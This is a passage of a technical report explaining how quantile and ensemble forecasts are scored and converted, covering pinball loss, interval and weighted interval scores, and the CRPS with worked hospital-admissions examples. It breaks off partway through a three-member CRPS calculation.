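# Scoring quantile forecasts and ensemble forecasts, and converting between them

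## Quantile forecasts and ensemble forecasts

A probabilistic forecast assigns probabilities to the possible values of a future quantity, whereas a point forecast gives a single value. Weather services, health agencies, grid operators and banks use probabilistic forecasts because many decisions depend on the chance of an unusual outcome. For example, a hospital that expects 100 admissions tomorrow also needs to know how likely it is to have 120 or more.

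Forecasters can express a probabilistic forecast in several ways. One is to name a distribution and its parameters, such as a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 10. Quantile and ensemble forecasts need no formula. A quantile forecast is a list of values, each paired with the probability that the outcome will fall at or below it. An ensemble forecast is a finite set of possible outcomes, usually weighted equally. Both can describe the same belief, and forecasters often convert one into the other. However, they require different scores, and reducing an ensemble to quantiles can lose information.

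### One day, written both ways

Quantile forecasts and ensemble forecasts both represent a cumulative distribution function, usually written F. For a future quantity Y, F(x) is the probability that Y is x or less, so F rises from 0 to 1 as x increases. The quantile function Q does the reverse, taking a probability τ and returning the smallest x at which F(x) is at least τ. The probability τ is called the quantile level, and Q(τ) is the quantile at that level. The median is the quantile at level 0.5, and the deciles are the quantiles at levels 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9.

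Take a hospital's admissions on two successive days, and suppose the forecaster believes that each day's total follows a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 10. (Admissions come in whole numbers, so the normal curve is a smooth stand-in. A standard deviation of 10 is what chance alone would produce if patients arrived independently of one another at an average of 100 a day.) As a quantile forecast made of the nine deciles, the first day looks like this:

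| Quantile level | Admissions |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 87.2 |
| 0.2 | 91.6 |
| 0.3 | 94.8 |
| 0.4 | 97.5 |
| 0.5 | 100.0 |
| 0.6 | 102.5 |
| 0.7 | 105.2 |
| 0.8 | 108.4 |
| 0.9 | 112.8 |

Each entry is 100 plus 10 times the matching quantile of the standard normal distribution. At level 0.9 the entry is 100 + 10 × 1.28 = 112.8, so the forecaster is 90% sure that admissions will not exceed 112.8.

A pair of quantiles makes a prediction interval, a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. The central interval with probability 1 − α runs from the quantile at level α/2 to the quantile at level 1 − α/2. With α = 0.2, the 80% interval here is 87.2 to 112.8. The nine deciles therefore give the median and four nested central intervals, at 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%.

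The list fixes F at nine points and leaves the rest unspecified. It gives a 10% chance of more than 112.8 admissions but doesn't show whether that means 115 or 200. Interpolating between neighbouring deciles is fairly safe, but Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Model Forecasts*, call extrapolating beyond the outermost ones unreliable for a model that learned only the levels from 0.1 to 0.9.

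Now the same day as an ensemble of ten members, a member being one possible outcome:

86, 89, 95, 96, 98, 99, 103, 107, 111, 119

These are values that ten random draws from the forecaster's normal distribution could plausibly give. Their mean is 100.3 and their standard deviation is 10.0, close to the original. The probability of an event under an ensemble is the fraction of members in which it occurs. Nine of the ten members lie at or below 112.8, which agrees with the forecaster's 0.9 quantile. Six of the ten lie at or below 100, whereas the forecaster's distribution puts exactly half its probability there. That difference is sampling noise, and a ten-member ensemble can only give probabilities in steps of a tenth.

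### Two days at once

The example so far has used only the first day. A marginal forecast is the predicted distribution of one quantity at one time. The hospital has two, one for each day, and they happen to be identical. A joint forecast is the predicted distribution of admissions on both days, including how the two are related. It can be used to answer questions that involve both days, such as how likely admissions are to exceed 110 on both.

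*A Hydrologist's Guide to the CRPS* (2025), a technical memorandum from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), illustrates the difference with the flow at the end of a large river catchment over two days. Heavy rain tends to make the flow high on both days, and no rain leaves it low on both. Very high flow one day and low flow the next is very unlikely, even when each is fairly likely on its own.

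An ensemble can carry this kind of information because each member can be a trajectory, which is one complete possible future over several times, places or variables. For the hospital, a trajectory is a pair such as 111 admissions on the first day and 104 on the second. If most members that are high on the first day are also high on the second, the ensemble represents a forecast in which busy days cluster. Two lists of deciles, one for each day, cannot record this. A copula is the function that joins marginal distributions into a joint distribution, and it contains all the dependence between them. The hospital example fixes the two marginals but does not specify the copula, since many joint forecasts fit the same deciles.

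### Who issues which form

Weather centres run ensembles, and the large ones in Europe and the United States have done so since 1992. They cannot measure the present state of the atmosphere exactly, and small errors in it grow, so they run the model many times from slightly different starting points. According to ECMWF's memorandum, each run of a physics-based model keeps the physical properties that the model enforces, such as the balance between water entering and leaving a river basin. Every member is therefore a physically coherent trajectory that already includes the dependence between one day and the next.

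Epidemic forecasting projects mostly collect quantiles. *Mixture Distributions for Probabilistic Forecasts of Disease Outbreaks* (Wadsworth, Niemi and Reich, 2023) describes how this came about in the United States. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began an annual influenza forecasting competition in the 2013–14 season and for years asked teams for probabilities over a fixed set of bins. Since the 2021–22 season it has asked for quantiles of weekly hospitalisations. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which has collected forecasts from dozens of academic teams since the spring of 2020, asks for a median and a set of prediction intervals, whose endpoints are also quantiles.

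Part of the reason is that one shared format lets the organisers compare teams and combine their forecasts. Storage is another reason. By April 2022 the Hub's repository held 85 million forecasts and took up more than 11.7 gigabytes. An ensemble would need at least dozens or hundreds of values for each prediction, and some statistical methods produce tens of thousands. The drawback, according to Wadsworth and colleagues, is that fewer scoring methods work with quantiles.

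Time-series foundation models, neural networks that forecast series they did not see in training, are the newest large group of forecast issuers. *Timestral* (2026), the technical report on a family of such models from the company Mistral, describes quantile output as the common choice and explains the drawbacks of sampling trajectories instead. To sample a trajectory, such a model usually predicts a short stretch, feeds that prediction back in as if it were data, and continues. It must repeat this for every ensemble member, and errors can compound along the way. Timestral returns quantiles for up to 1,024 future steps in a single pass.

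The Chronos models illustrate this trade-off. The original Chronos sampled trajectories, while its successors, Chronos-Bolt and Chronos-2, output quantiles. According to Perez-Diaz and colleagues, the developers reported that the successors were more accurate and much faster. However, their quantiles can't answer questions about several steps together without further assumptions. *Chronos-2* (2025) covers 21 levels from 0.01 to 0.99, whereas earlier pretrained models usually covered the nine deciles. When Perez-Diaz and colleagues surveyed published models in late 2025, two-thirds produced only point forecasts or the parameters of a named distribution for each step.

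### Two meanings of "ensemble"

Epidemiologists and meteorologists use the word "ensemble" for different things. Weather forecasters normally mean a set of runs, each a possible outcome. The organisers of the COVID-19 Forecast Hub mean a single forecast that combines the submissions of many teams, and which often beats the individual ones. Wadsworth and colleagues use "ensemble forecast" in this second sense throughout, and call a set of possible outcomes a "sample distribution".

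The two meanings cause confusion because the Hub publishes its "ensemble" as a median with intervals. In a weather forecaster's terms, that is a quantile forecast, and it has no members. The *Ensemble forecasts* page in the documentation for scoringrules, a forecast-scoring library, warns about the double meaning and uses the meteorological one. From here on, "ensemble" means a set of possible outcomes.

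### Three readings of the same members

Forecasters interpret a set of ensemble members in three ways, which give different probabilities that the hospital will see more than 119 admissions, the highest of the ten members here. Under the forecaster's normal distribution, that probability is 2.9%.

One reading is that the members are a random sample from an underlying distribution that we can't fully observe. This reading is natural in weather forecasting. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods* (2026) treats members that share a start date as, to a good approximation, independent draws from one predictive distribution. The ten numbers are then only evidence about that distribution, and another set of runs would have given different numbers. The fact that no member exceeds 119 is only weak evidence against higher values, because an event with a 2.9% chance fails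 to appear in ten independent draws about three times in four.

Another reading treats the members themselves as the forecast. The distribution function F(x) is then the share of members at or below x, a step function that rises by one tenth at each member. It gives more than 119 admissions a probability of exactly zero, which is hard to believe of real hospitals. The scoringrules developers still make this reading their default. They argue, reasonably, that whoever acts on the forecast has only the members to go on and cannot use the unseen distribution.

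The remaining reading is that the sorted members are quantiles. The members come without levels, so the levels have to be assigned. A common convention gives the i-th lowest of M members the level (i − 0.5)/M. Zamo and Naveau (2017), in *Estimation of the Continuous Ranked Probability Score with Limited Information*, take this convention from work by the statistician Jochen Bröcker. With ten members, the levels are 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. The member at 119 becomes the 0.95 quantile, and the chance of exceeding it becomes 5%.

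A forecaster can also build an ensemble this way on purpose. The quantiles of the hospital's normal distribution at those ten levels are 83.6, 89.6, 93.3, 96.1, 98.7, 101.3, 103.9, 106.7, 110.4 and 116.4. Unlike the random draws, they are evenly spaced in probability and contain no sampling noise. The levels are still a choice, and Zamo and Naveau also test 1/M, 2/M and so on, with the top level set slightly below 1 because the normal distribution has no finite quantile at 1. With ten members, this gives the nine deciles in the table above plus the 0.99 quantile, 123.3.

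So the same distribution can give at least two different "quantile ensembles", and a reader given only a list of ten values cannot tell which convention produced it, or whether it is a random sample. This matters because Zamo and Naveau found that the most accurate way to compute the standard ensemble score, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), differs between random samples and quantiles.

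### Honest scores, calibration and sharpness

A score is a number computed from a forecast and the outcome that followed. Some papers define scores so that higher is better, including an influential 2007 paper by Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery. Most recent work treats the score as a penalty, so lower is better, and this report does the same.

The basic demand on a score is that it should not pay a forecaster to report something other than what they believe. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, put it formally. Write S(P, y) for the penalty when the forecast is the distribution P and the outcome is y, and S(P, Q) for the average penalty when outcomes actually follow the distribution Q. The score is a proper scoring rule if

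S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q.

A forecaster who believes Q then expects to score at least as well by reporting Q as by reporting anything else. The score is strictly proper if every report P other than Q has a worse expected score.

A plausible score can easily fail this test. Suppose the hospital wants the probability of more than 105 admissions, and the penalty is the distance between the forecaster's reported probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if admissions exceed 105 and 0 if they do not. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.31 has an expected penalty of 0.31 × 0.69 + 0.69 × 0.31, or 0.43, for reporting 0.31, but only 0.31 for reporting 0. Brehmer and Gneiting show that the best report under this score is always 0 or 1, whatever the forecaster believes. If the distance is squared, the expected penalty for reporting 0.31 falls to 0.21 while the penalty for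 reporting 0 stays at 0.31, so the honest report is better. The squared version is the Brier score, which dates from 1950 and is strictly proper.

Ensembles are open to the same problem. Zamo and Naveau examine a proposed variant of the CRPS that replaces a square with an absolute value, and show that placing every ensemble member at the median minimises it. For the hospital, all ten members would equal 100, so the forecast would show no uncertainty.

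A single outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, so comparisons use the average score over many forecasts. With a proper score, no forecaster can get a better average in the long run than one who reports the true distribution. But Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so the choice of score has to fit the use of the forecast.

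A good score rewards calibration and sharpness. Calibration is agreement between the stated probabilities and how often outcomes occur. For example, over many days, admissions should fall at or below the forecaster's 0.9 quantile on about 90% of them. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecast is, regardless of the outcome. The usual principle, which *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) credits to Gneiting and colleagues, is to maximise sharpness subject to calibration.

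Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. Suppose the hospital's expected number of admissions now changes from day to day, and daily totals over a whole year follow a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 20. One forecaster ignores the season and the day of the week and issues that yearly distribution every morning. Their 80% interval is about 51 admissions wide and contains the outcome 80% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless for staffing. A second forecaster works out each day's expected total and knows that actual totals vary around it with a standard deviation of 10. Their 80% intervals are half as wide and also contain the outcome 80% of the time. A third has the same information as the second but wants to look more precise, and claims a standard deviation of 5. Their 80% intervals are only about 13 admissions wide, but contain the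 outcome on only 48% of days.

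## Scoring quantile forecasts: pinball loss and interval scores

The hospital's quantile forecast is a list of nine numbers, and the usual way to score it is to score each number separately and then combine the results. The score for a single quantile is the pinball loss, which many papers call the quantile loss or quantile score. For a forecast q at quantile level τ and an outcome y, the loss is

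τ × (y − q) if y is q or more, and (1 − τ) × (q − y) if y is less than q.

At level 0.9, the pinball loss is 0.9 times the error when admissions exceed the forecast and 0.1 times the error when they fall below it. The forecaster's 0.9 quantile for the first day is 112.8. If 120 patients arrive, the loss is 0.9 × 7.2 = 6.48. If 100 arrive, the loss is 0.1 × 12.8 = 1.28, which is smaller even though the forecast is further from the outcome.

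### Why the true quantile has the lowest expected loss

Suppose outcomes follow a continuous distribution function F. Writing E for the average over outcomes, the expected loss of a forecast q is

L(q) = τ × E[max(Y − q, 0)] + (1 − τ) × E[max(q − Y, 0)].

Now raise q by a tiny amount. Every outcome above q gets closer to the forecast by that amount, and such outcomes have probability 1 − F(q). Every outcome below q gets further away by the same amount, and these have probability F(q). The derivative is therefore

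L′(q) = −τ × (1 − F(q)) + (1 − τ) × F(q) = F(q) − τ.

The expected loss falls as q increases while F(q) is less than τ and rises once F(q) is greater, so it is lowest where F(q) = τ, the quantile at level τ. For the hospital, reporting 112.8 at level 0.9 has an expected loss of 1.75, compared with 2.08 for reporting 120 and 3.99 for reporting the median, 100. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (Fakoor, Kim and colleagues, 2021) explains that the same property lets statisticians fit quantile models by minimising the pinball loss over past data, a method that goes back to Koenker and Bassett in 1978.

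If F is flat at height τ, every value on the flat stretch is a τ-quantile and minimizes the expected loss. In the ten-member ensemble of the previous section, five members are at or below 98 and the next is 99, so any number from 98 to 99 is a median.

The true quantile also minimises scores other than the pinball loss. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) describes the whole family, up to mild regularity conditions. Each score replaces the distance between q and y with the distance between g(q) and g(y), where g can be any non-decreasing function. Taking g to be the logarithm, for example, gives a score based on ratios instead of differences.

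They also show that every member of the family is a weighted mixture of very simple scores, each tied to one threshold, such as the hospital's capacity. Suppose the hospital can handle 110 admissions, and opening an overflow ward costs a tenth as much as being caught without one. The ward is worth opening if the chance of exceeding 110 is more than one in ten, which means the 0.9 quantile is above 110. In general, with a cost C and an avoidable loss L, the relevant quantile level is 1 − C/L. Opening the ward needlessly wastes 0.1 of L, and failing to open it when it was needed costs an extra 0.9 of L. These are the two rates in the pinball loss. Adding up the 0.9 charge over every possible capacity from 112.8 to 120 gives the 6.48 above. So the pinball loss at level 0.9 suits a user with that cost ratio and no particular capacity in mind. A hospital that cares only about the 110 threshold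 could reasonably rank two imperfect forecasters differently.

### The interval score

A central prediction interval is a pair of quantiles, so a hospital can score one by combining two pinball losses. The standard version is the interval score, which dates back to work by Dunsmore in 1968 and Winkler in 1972. For a central interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, it is

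IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × max(l − y, 0) + (2/α) × max(y − u, 0).

The interval score is the width of the interval plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. The penalty grows with the distance from the interval, and it grows faster for intervals with higher nominal coverage. For the hospital's 80% interval, from 87.2 to 112.8, α is 0.2 and the penalty is 2/α = 10 per admission outside the interval. If 100 patients arrive, the score is the width, 25.6. If 120 arrive, it is 25.6 + 10 × 7.2 = 97.6.

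Because of the factor 2/α, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the quantiles they believe. *Beyond Pinball Loss* (2020) differentiates the expected score with respect to the lower end l and gets −1 + (2/α) × F(l). Raising l by one admission saves one unit of width but adds 2/α on the days when the outcome falls below it. The saving equals the expected penalty when F(l) = α/2, so the best lower end is the α/2 quantile. The same reasoning puts the upper end at the 1 − α/2 quantile.

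The interval score equals twice the sum of the pinball losses at the interval's two endpoints, divided by α. With 120 admissions, the loss is 3.28 at level 0.1 and 6.48 at level 0.9, so the interval score is again 2 × 9.76 / 0.2 = 97.6.

This only works for intervals tied to fixed quantile levels. A forecaster might prefer to report the shortest interval that contains the outcome 80% of the time, which for a skewed distribution is not the central one. According to *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning*, no score has its lowest expected value at the shortest interval. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, use only central intervals for this reason. They add that the interval score is the only proper score available that doesn't change when forecast and outcome shift by the same amount. A one-day-ahead forecast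 of the hospital's running total therefore scores the same as a forecast of the day's admissions.

### The weighted interval score

One interval describes a distribution poorly. The score for an 80% interval is the same whether 90 or 110 patients arrive, and it contains nothing about the median. The weighted interval score (WIS), which Bracher and colleagues proposed for the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, combines the median m with K central intervals:

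WIS = [½ × |y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × ISₖ] / (K + ½),

where the sum runs over the K intervals. Multiplying by αₖ/2 cancels the 2/αₖ in the penalty. Each interval then contributes αₖ/2 times its width, plus the plain distance by which the outcome missed it. The nine deciles give K = 4, and with 120 admissions the terms are:

| Part of the forecast | α | Weighted width | Weighted penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
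| 80% interval, 87.2 to 112.8 | 0.2 | 2.56 | 7.2 |
| 60% interval, 91.6 to 108.4 | 0.4 | 3.36 | 11.6 |
| 40% interval, 94.8 to 105.2 | 0.6 | 3.12 | 14.8 |
| 20% interval, 97.5 to 102.5 | 0.8 | 2.00 | 17.5 |
| Median, 100 | none | 0 | 10.0 |
| Total | | 11.04 | 61.1 |

Dividing the total, 72.14, by 4.5 gives a WIS of 16.0. A point forecast of 100 would have scored its absolute error, 20. If exactly 100 patients had arrived, the WIS would have been 2.5 and the point forecast would have scored 0. The WIS is measured in admissions and equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single value.

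The formula is easier to understand as an average of doubled pinball losses:

WIS = (1/N) × Σ 2 × (pinball loss at level τₙ),

where N = 2K + 1 is the number of quantiles, counting the median. The nine pinball losses here also add up to 72.14, and doubling that and dividing by nine gives 16.0 again. This follows from the link between the interval score and the pinball loss: the weight α/2 cancels the division by α, so each interval becomes the plain sum of the losses at its two ends. The average runs over quantile levels, which is why the WIS approximates the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), the same average taken over all levels from 0 to 1.

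Of the 16.0 in the table, 2.5 is width and 13.6 is penalty. The penalty is all for underprediction because the outcome was above the median, whereas an outcome below it would have counted as overprediction. Bracher and colleagues use this split to compare two statistical models, KCDE and SARIMA, on one-week-ahead forecasts of influenza-like illness in the United States in 2016–17. The two models' intervals had similar widths, but SARIMA had larger penalties and an average WIS of 0.35 percentage points, against 0.25 for KCDE.

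They describe the width as a measure of sharpness and the penalties as a measure of calibration. This is a useful shorthand, but even a perfectly calibrated forecaster has nonzero expected penalties. In the hospital example, the honest forecaster reports the true standard deviation of 10 and has an expected WIS of 6.2, of which 3.7 is penalty. Claiming a standard deviation of 5 halves the width term from 2.5 to 1.2 but raises the expected penalty to 5.3 and the total to 6.6. Overconfidence therefore worsens the expected WIS, but only by about 6%. The expected score for the 80% interval alone worsens by 26%, from 35.1 to 44.4. The WIS changes less because it includes levels near the median, where the two forecasts hardly differ.

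Because the WIS is in the units of the forecast quantity, large targets dominate an average across places. Bracher and colleagues defend this, arguing that a forecast of 200 deaths when 400 occur deserves a larger penalty than a forecast of 2 when 4 occur. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), which scores AI forecasting systems on questions with many different units, compares systems only within each question and never averages the raw WIS across questions. Averaging makes sense for deaths, which can be added across states, but not for answers in unrelated units.

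### A factor of two, and other differences in scale

Published quantile scores often can't be compared without checking how they are defined. Bracher and colleagues include a factor of two in their quantile score, so the hospital's loss of 6.48 becomes 12.96. Bosse (2026) does the same in *Scoring rules in scoringutils*, the guide to an R package for evaluating forecasts. Fakoor and colleagues leave the factor out, as do Ehm and colleagues. The 2014 Global Energy Forecasting Competition averaged pinball losses without the factor, so its score is half the WIS.

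Other differences are larger. Fakoor and colleagues also use the name WIS but don't divide by the number of levels, so the hospital's nine losses, doubled and summed, come to 144.3 instead of 16.0. *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (2026) defines the interval score as the plain sum of the two pinball losses, which for an 80% interval is a tenth of the original, 9.76 instead of 97.6. An early version of Bracher and colleagues' preprint counted the median's error twice and divided by K + 1, which would have given 16.4 here. They revised the formula because it did not exactly match the average of pinball losses. A difference in scale alone doesn't affect a ranking of forecasters scored with the same formula at the same levels, but it can make one study's forecasts look twice as good as another's. The early preprint formula could reverse the order of two forecasters, because it also gives the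 median's error more weight relative to the intervals.

### What the WIS is strictly proper for

The WIS is not strictly proper for whole distributions, because a wrong distribution can score as well as the true one, although Bosse's guide calls it strictly proper without qualification. For example, two forecasts can share the hospital's nine deciles while one puts the top tenth of its probability between 112.8 and 115 and the other spreads it from 112.8 to 200. Both get the same WIS for every possible outcome, even if the short-tailed forecast is the true distribution.

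The WIS is strictly proper for the list of quantiles. Each term has its lowest expected value only at the true quantile for its level, provided that F has no flat stretch there. Any other list therefore has a worse expected total, as long as every level has a positive weight. *On robust Bayesian causal inference* (2025) makes the same distinction for a single interval, where the score is strictly proper for the two endpoints but only proper, not strictly proper, for the whole distribution. *Online Quantile Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (Kim, Mahoney and colleagues, 2026) avoids the confusion by defining a proper loss relative to a stated set of levels.

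A forecaster scored on deciles has no reason to think carefully about the worst day in a hundred, because their beliefs about the distribution beyond the 0.9 quantile can't change their score. A known theorem shows that, under regularity conditions, any proper loss for a set of quantiles is a sum of separate losses, one per level, so combining the reported levels differently won't recover the missing information.

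### Why quantiles have no logarithmic score

The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability, or probability density, that the forecast gave to the outcome. The organisers of the CDC's influenza competition used it on binned forecasts. It cannot be computed directly from a quantile forecast, because a set of quantiles does not specify the probability or density at the outcome.

Interpolation can estimate the density between two quantiles reasonably well. The hospital's deciles put a tenth of the probability between 108.4 and 112.8, and spreading it evenly gives a density of 0.023 at 110, close to the normal distribution's 0.024. Outside the outermost quantiles there is nothing to interpolate between, and distributions with the same deciles can have very different logarithmic scores. If 120 patients arrive, the normal distribution has a score of −5.2, spreading the top tenth evenly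 from 112.8 to 200 gives −6.8, and spreading it from 112.8 to 115 gives minus infinity.

The scorer can't drop these cases either, because they have the most influence on the average. Bracher and colleagues note that the Hub's widest interval covers 98%, so even a perfectly calibrated model forecasting more than 50 states and territories will have about one outcome outside it each week. They add that asking for more extreme quantiles would only move the problem further into the tails, and that forecasters may not be comfortable supplying them. The organisers of the influenza competition truncated the score at −10 so that one bad week couldn't ruin a model's average, but the truncated score is no longer proper.

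The two scores can disagree even when both are available. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts that follow negative binomial distributions, which are used for counts that vary more than independent arrivals would. Forecast F has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of about 31, while forecast G has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of about 27. The outcome is 190, far above both means.

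| | Forecast F | Forecast G |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 60 | 80 |
| 0.95 quantile | 118 | 128 |
| Logarithmic score (higher is better) | −9.37 | −9.69 |
| WIS, 23 levels (lower is better) | 103.9 | 87.8 |

F has the better logarithmic score because its slightly heavier tail gave 190 a probability of about 1 in 12,000, against 1 in 16,000 for G. G has the better WIS because its quantiles are closer to 190. If these were forecasts of the number of hospital beds needed, a planner who prepared for the 0.95 quantile would have had 128 beds under G and 118 under F. Both are far too few, but G was more useful. Bracher and colleagues therefore favour the WIS for decisions of this kind. They concede that the logarithmic score may be the better choice if a single badly wrong forecast would have very serious consequences.

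Both scores are proper, and a single outcome can't show which is better. They can also disagree when averaged over real forecasts. When Bracher and colleagues rescored 26 models from the 2016–17 influenza season, two closely related models did comparatively well on the WIS but exceptionally badly on the logarithmic score. Their central forecasts were fairly accurate, but their tails were much too thin. Both scores ranked the same three models best.

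### Choosing levels and weights

The WIS uses only the quantiles at the reported levels, so the choice of levels affects the score. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub asks for 23 levels: 0.01, 0.025, 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, 0.975 and 0.99. The 2014 energy competition asked for all 99 percentiles. The M5 forecasting competition, held in 2020, used nine levels: the median and the endpoints of the 50%, 67%, 95% and 99% intervals.

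The Hub's four extra tail levels are closer together than the rest, so its WIS puts slightly more weight on the tails than the CRPS does. Uneven spacing has a larger effect on sparse grids. *Cluster-Aware Conformal Calibration for Spatio-Temporal Distributional Prediction* (2026) gives the example of five levels, 0.05, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.95, and uses the trapezoidal rule to weight each one by the range of levels it represents. The median gets a weight of 0.25 and the outermost levels get 0.1 each. Equal weights would approximate the CRPS less well.

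Weighting all levels equally doesn't give them equal influence on the average. For the hospital's normal distribution, even a perfect forecast has an expected doubled pinball loss of 8.0 at the median and only 0.5 at level 0.99, so errors near the centre dominate. *Probabilistic Forecasting of Regional Net-load with Conditional Extremes and Gridded NWP* (2021), a study of electricity demand, criticises the average for this. A user who cares about the tails could give them more weight, since any positive weights keep the score strictly proper for the quantiles. *Fused LASSO as Non-Crossing Quantile Regression* (2024) compares forecasts under equal weights, weights that favour the centre and weights that favour the left tail. If the user knows their costs, the level 1 − C/L is a better guide than any of these weightings, as *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*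 (2023) also notes.

### Extreme quantiles

Weighting the tails more heavily makes forecasters harder to rank, because outcomes there are rare. According to the electricity study, this makes losses at single tail quantiles too variable to distinguish between forecasting systems. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of extremes using continuous ranked probability score distributions* (2019) found the same problem with versions of the CRPS that stress high values. The ranking of forecasters could change between two nearly identical weightings, and at high thresholds there was no clear ranking.

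At very extreme levels, the pinball loss can't rank forecasts usefully. *Scoring Predictions at Extreme Quantiles* (Gandy, Jana and Veraart, 2020) considers a level τ so close to 1 that every competing forecast is above every outcome in the data. Each forecast's total loss is then (1 − τ) times the sum of its distances from the outcomes, so the lowest forecast always wins. Suppose three forecasters estimate the level that the hospital's admissions exceed on one day in 10,000, and the highest total in a year of data is 129. Forecasts of 131, 137 and 150 will rank in that order, from best to worst, although 137 is the correct answer for a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 10. The pinball loss is still proper here, but a year is far too little data to show this.

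Their remedy is to fit each method to a small part of the data and test it on a less extreme quantile, chosen so that the expected number of exceedances in the small sample matches the expected number at the original level in the full one. For 7,500 observations and a quantile with half an expected exceedance, the evaluator could fit each method to samples of about 357 and ask for the 0.9986 quantile. The remaining 7,143 observations should then contain about ten exceedances, enough for the pinball loss to be useful. In simulations this picked better methods than the ordinary loss, as long as the tail model they used fitted reasonably well in the smaller samples. But the evaluator has to be able to refit the forecasting method, so this doesn't work for a list of extreme quantiles that a team has already submitted.

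### Quantiles that cross

A quantile forecast should never decrease as the level rises. Models that estimate each level separately can break this rule, and so can combinations of teams' forecasts that weight the teams differently at each level. If a model puts the hospital's 0.05 quantile at 95 and its 0.25 quantile at 90, the forecast gives a 25% chance of 90 admissions or fewer but only a 5% chance of 95 or fewer, which is impossible.

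The usual repair is to sort the values, so that 90 goes with level 0.05 and 95 with level 0.25. *Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing* (2007) developed this as a general method called rearrangement. Fakoor and colleagues proved that sorting never raises the sum of pinball losses, whatever the outcome, and strictly lowers it if any quantiles had crossed. Swapping one crossed pair always lowers the sum by the gap between the levels times the gap between the values. Here that is 0.2 × 5 = 1, whether 80 patients arrive or 120. Sorting can be done by swapping crossed neighbours, so each step lowers the sum. The same guarantee holds for replacing crossed values with their average, 92.5 in this case.

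*CRPS Learning* (2021) recommends always sorting, and results on real data mostly support this. In *Fused LASSO as Non-Crossing Quantile Regression*, sorting improved almost every method tested. In *Crossing penalised CAViaR* (2025), sorting helped some models and made no difference to others.

But the guarantee depends on equal weights. Kim and colleagues worked out when sorting a pair of quantiles is safe under unequal weights, and showed that otherwise some outcome makes the sorted forecast score worse. The trapezoidal weights above don't meet their conditions. On the five-level grid, levels 0.05 and 0.25 have weights 0.1 and 0.225. If 90 patients arrive, the crossed forecast scores 0.1 × 0.95 × 5 = 0.48 on those two levels, and the sorted one scores 0.225 × 0.75 × 5 = 0.84. A forecaster should still sort before publishing, because a crossed list doesn't describe any distribution. Sorting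 may worsen the score under unequal weights, though, so it is better to prevent the crossing. Kim and colleagues' proposed method for combining teams' forecasts does this by choosing the quantiles at all levels together.

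## Scoring an ensemble for a single quantity: the CRPS

An ensemble comes without quantile levels, so a forecaster has to assign some before using the pinball loss. The usual score for an ensemble forecast of one quantity is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the whole forecast distribution with the outcome. Waghmare and Ziegel describe it as the most popular score for real-valued quantities in meteorology. It has two equivalent standard formulas.

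### Two formulas for one score

Let F be the forecast's distribution function and y the outcome. Let H(x) be 0 for x below y and 1 from y upwards, which is the distribution function of someone who knew the outcome in advance. Then

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − H(x))² dx.

At each threshold x, the squared difference is the Brier score for the event that admissions are x or fewer. The CRPS adds up these Brier scores over all thresholds. The other formula uses distances:

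CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from F. The two agree because the distance between two numbers is the length of the stretch of thresholds that separates them. A threshold x separates X from y with probability F + H − 2FH, and separates X from X′ with probability 2F(1 − F). Subtracting half of 2F(1 − F) from F + H − 2FH leaves H − 2FH + F². Since H is always 0 or 1, it equals its own square, so this is (F − H)².

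The expected distance to the outcome rewards forecasts that put their probability close to what happens. On its own it would be improper, because a forecaster could lower it by putting all the probability on the median. For the hospital's first day, the true normal distribution has an expected distance of 11.28 admissions, while a point forecast of 100 has only 7.98. The CRPS rewards spread by subtracting half the expected distance between two draws from the forecast. This subtracts 5.64 for the true distribution, leaving a score of 5.64, and nothing for the point forecast, whose score stays at 7.98.

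A credit of exactly half makes the score proper. If outcomes follow a distribution function G, the average of (F − H)² over outcomes is (F − G)² + G(1 − G), so

expected CRPS = ∫ (F − G)² dx + ∫ G(1 − G) dx.

The forecaster can affect only the integral of (F − G)², which is zero only when F equals G. The CRPS is therefore strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean. A perfect forecaster still expects to score the integral of G(1 − G), because the outcome is uncertain. For a normal distribution, this integral is the standard deviation divided by √π, which is 5.64 for the hospital.

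Like the WIS, the CRPS is in the units of the forecast quantity, equals the absolute error for a single-value forecast, and splits into a width part and a penalty for overprediction or underprediction. Bosse defines the width part as the score the forecast would have received if the outcome had equaled the forecast's median. The penalty is the remainder. If 120 patients arrive, the hospital's ten-member ensemble has a CRPS of 14.4, with 2.2 for width and 12.2 for underprediction.

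### Three members, step by step

Suppose an ensemble has three members, 90, 100 and 110, and 104 patients arrive. The members are 14, 4 and 6 away from the outcome, so the average distance is 24/3 = 8.

The distances between members are 10, 20 and 10, which add up to 40. The formulas for M members sum over every ordered pair, so each distance counts twice and the total is 80. There are two versions:

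ordinary CRPS = (1/M) Σ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2M²)) ΣΣ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

fair CRPS = (1/M) Σ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2M(M − 1))) ΣΣ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

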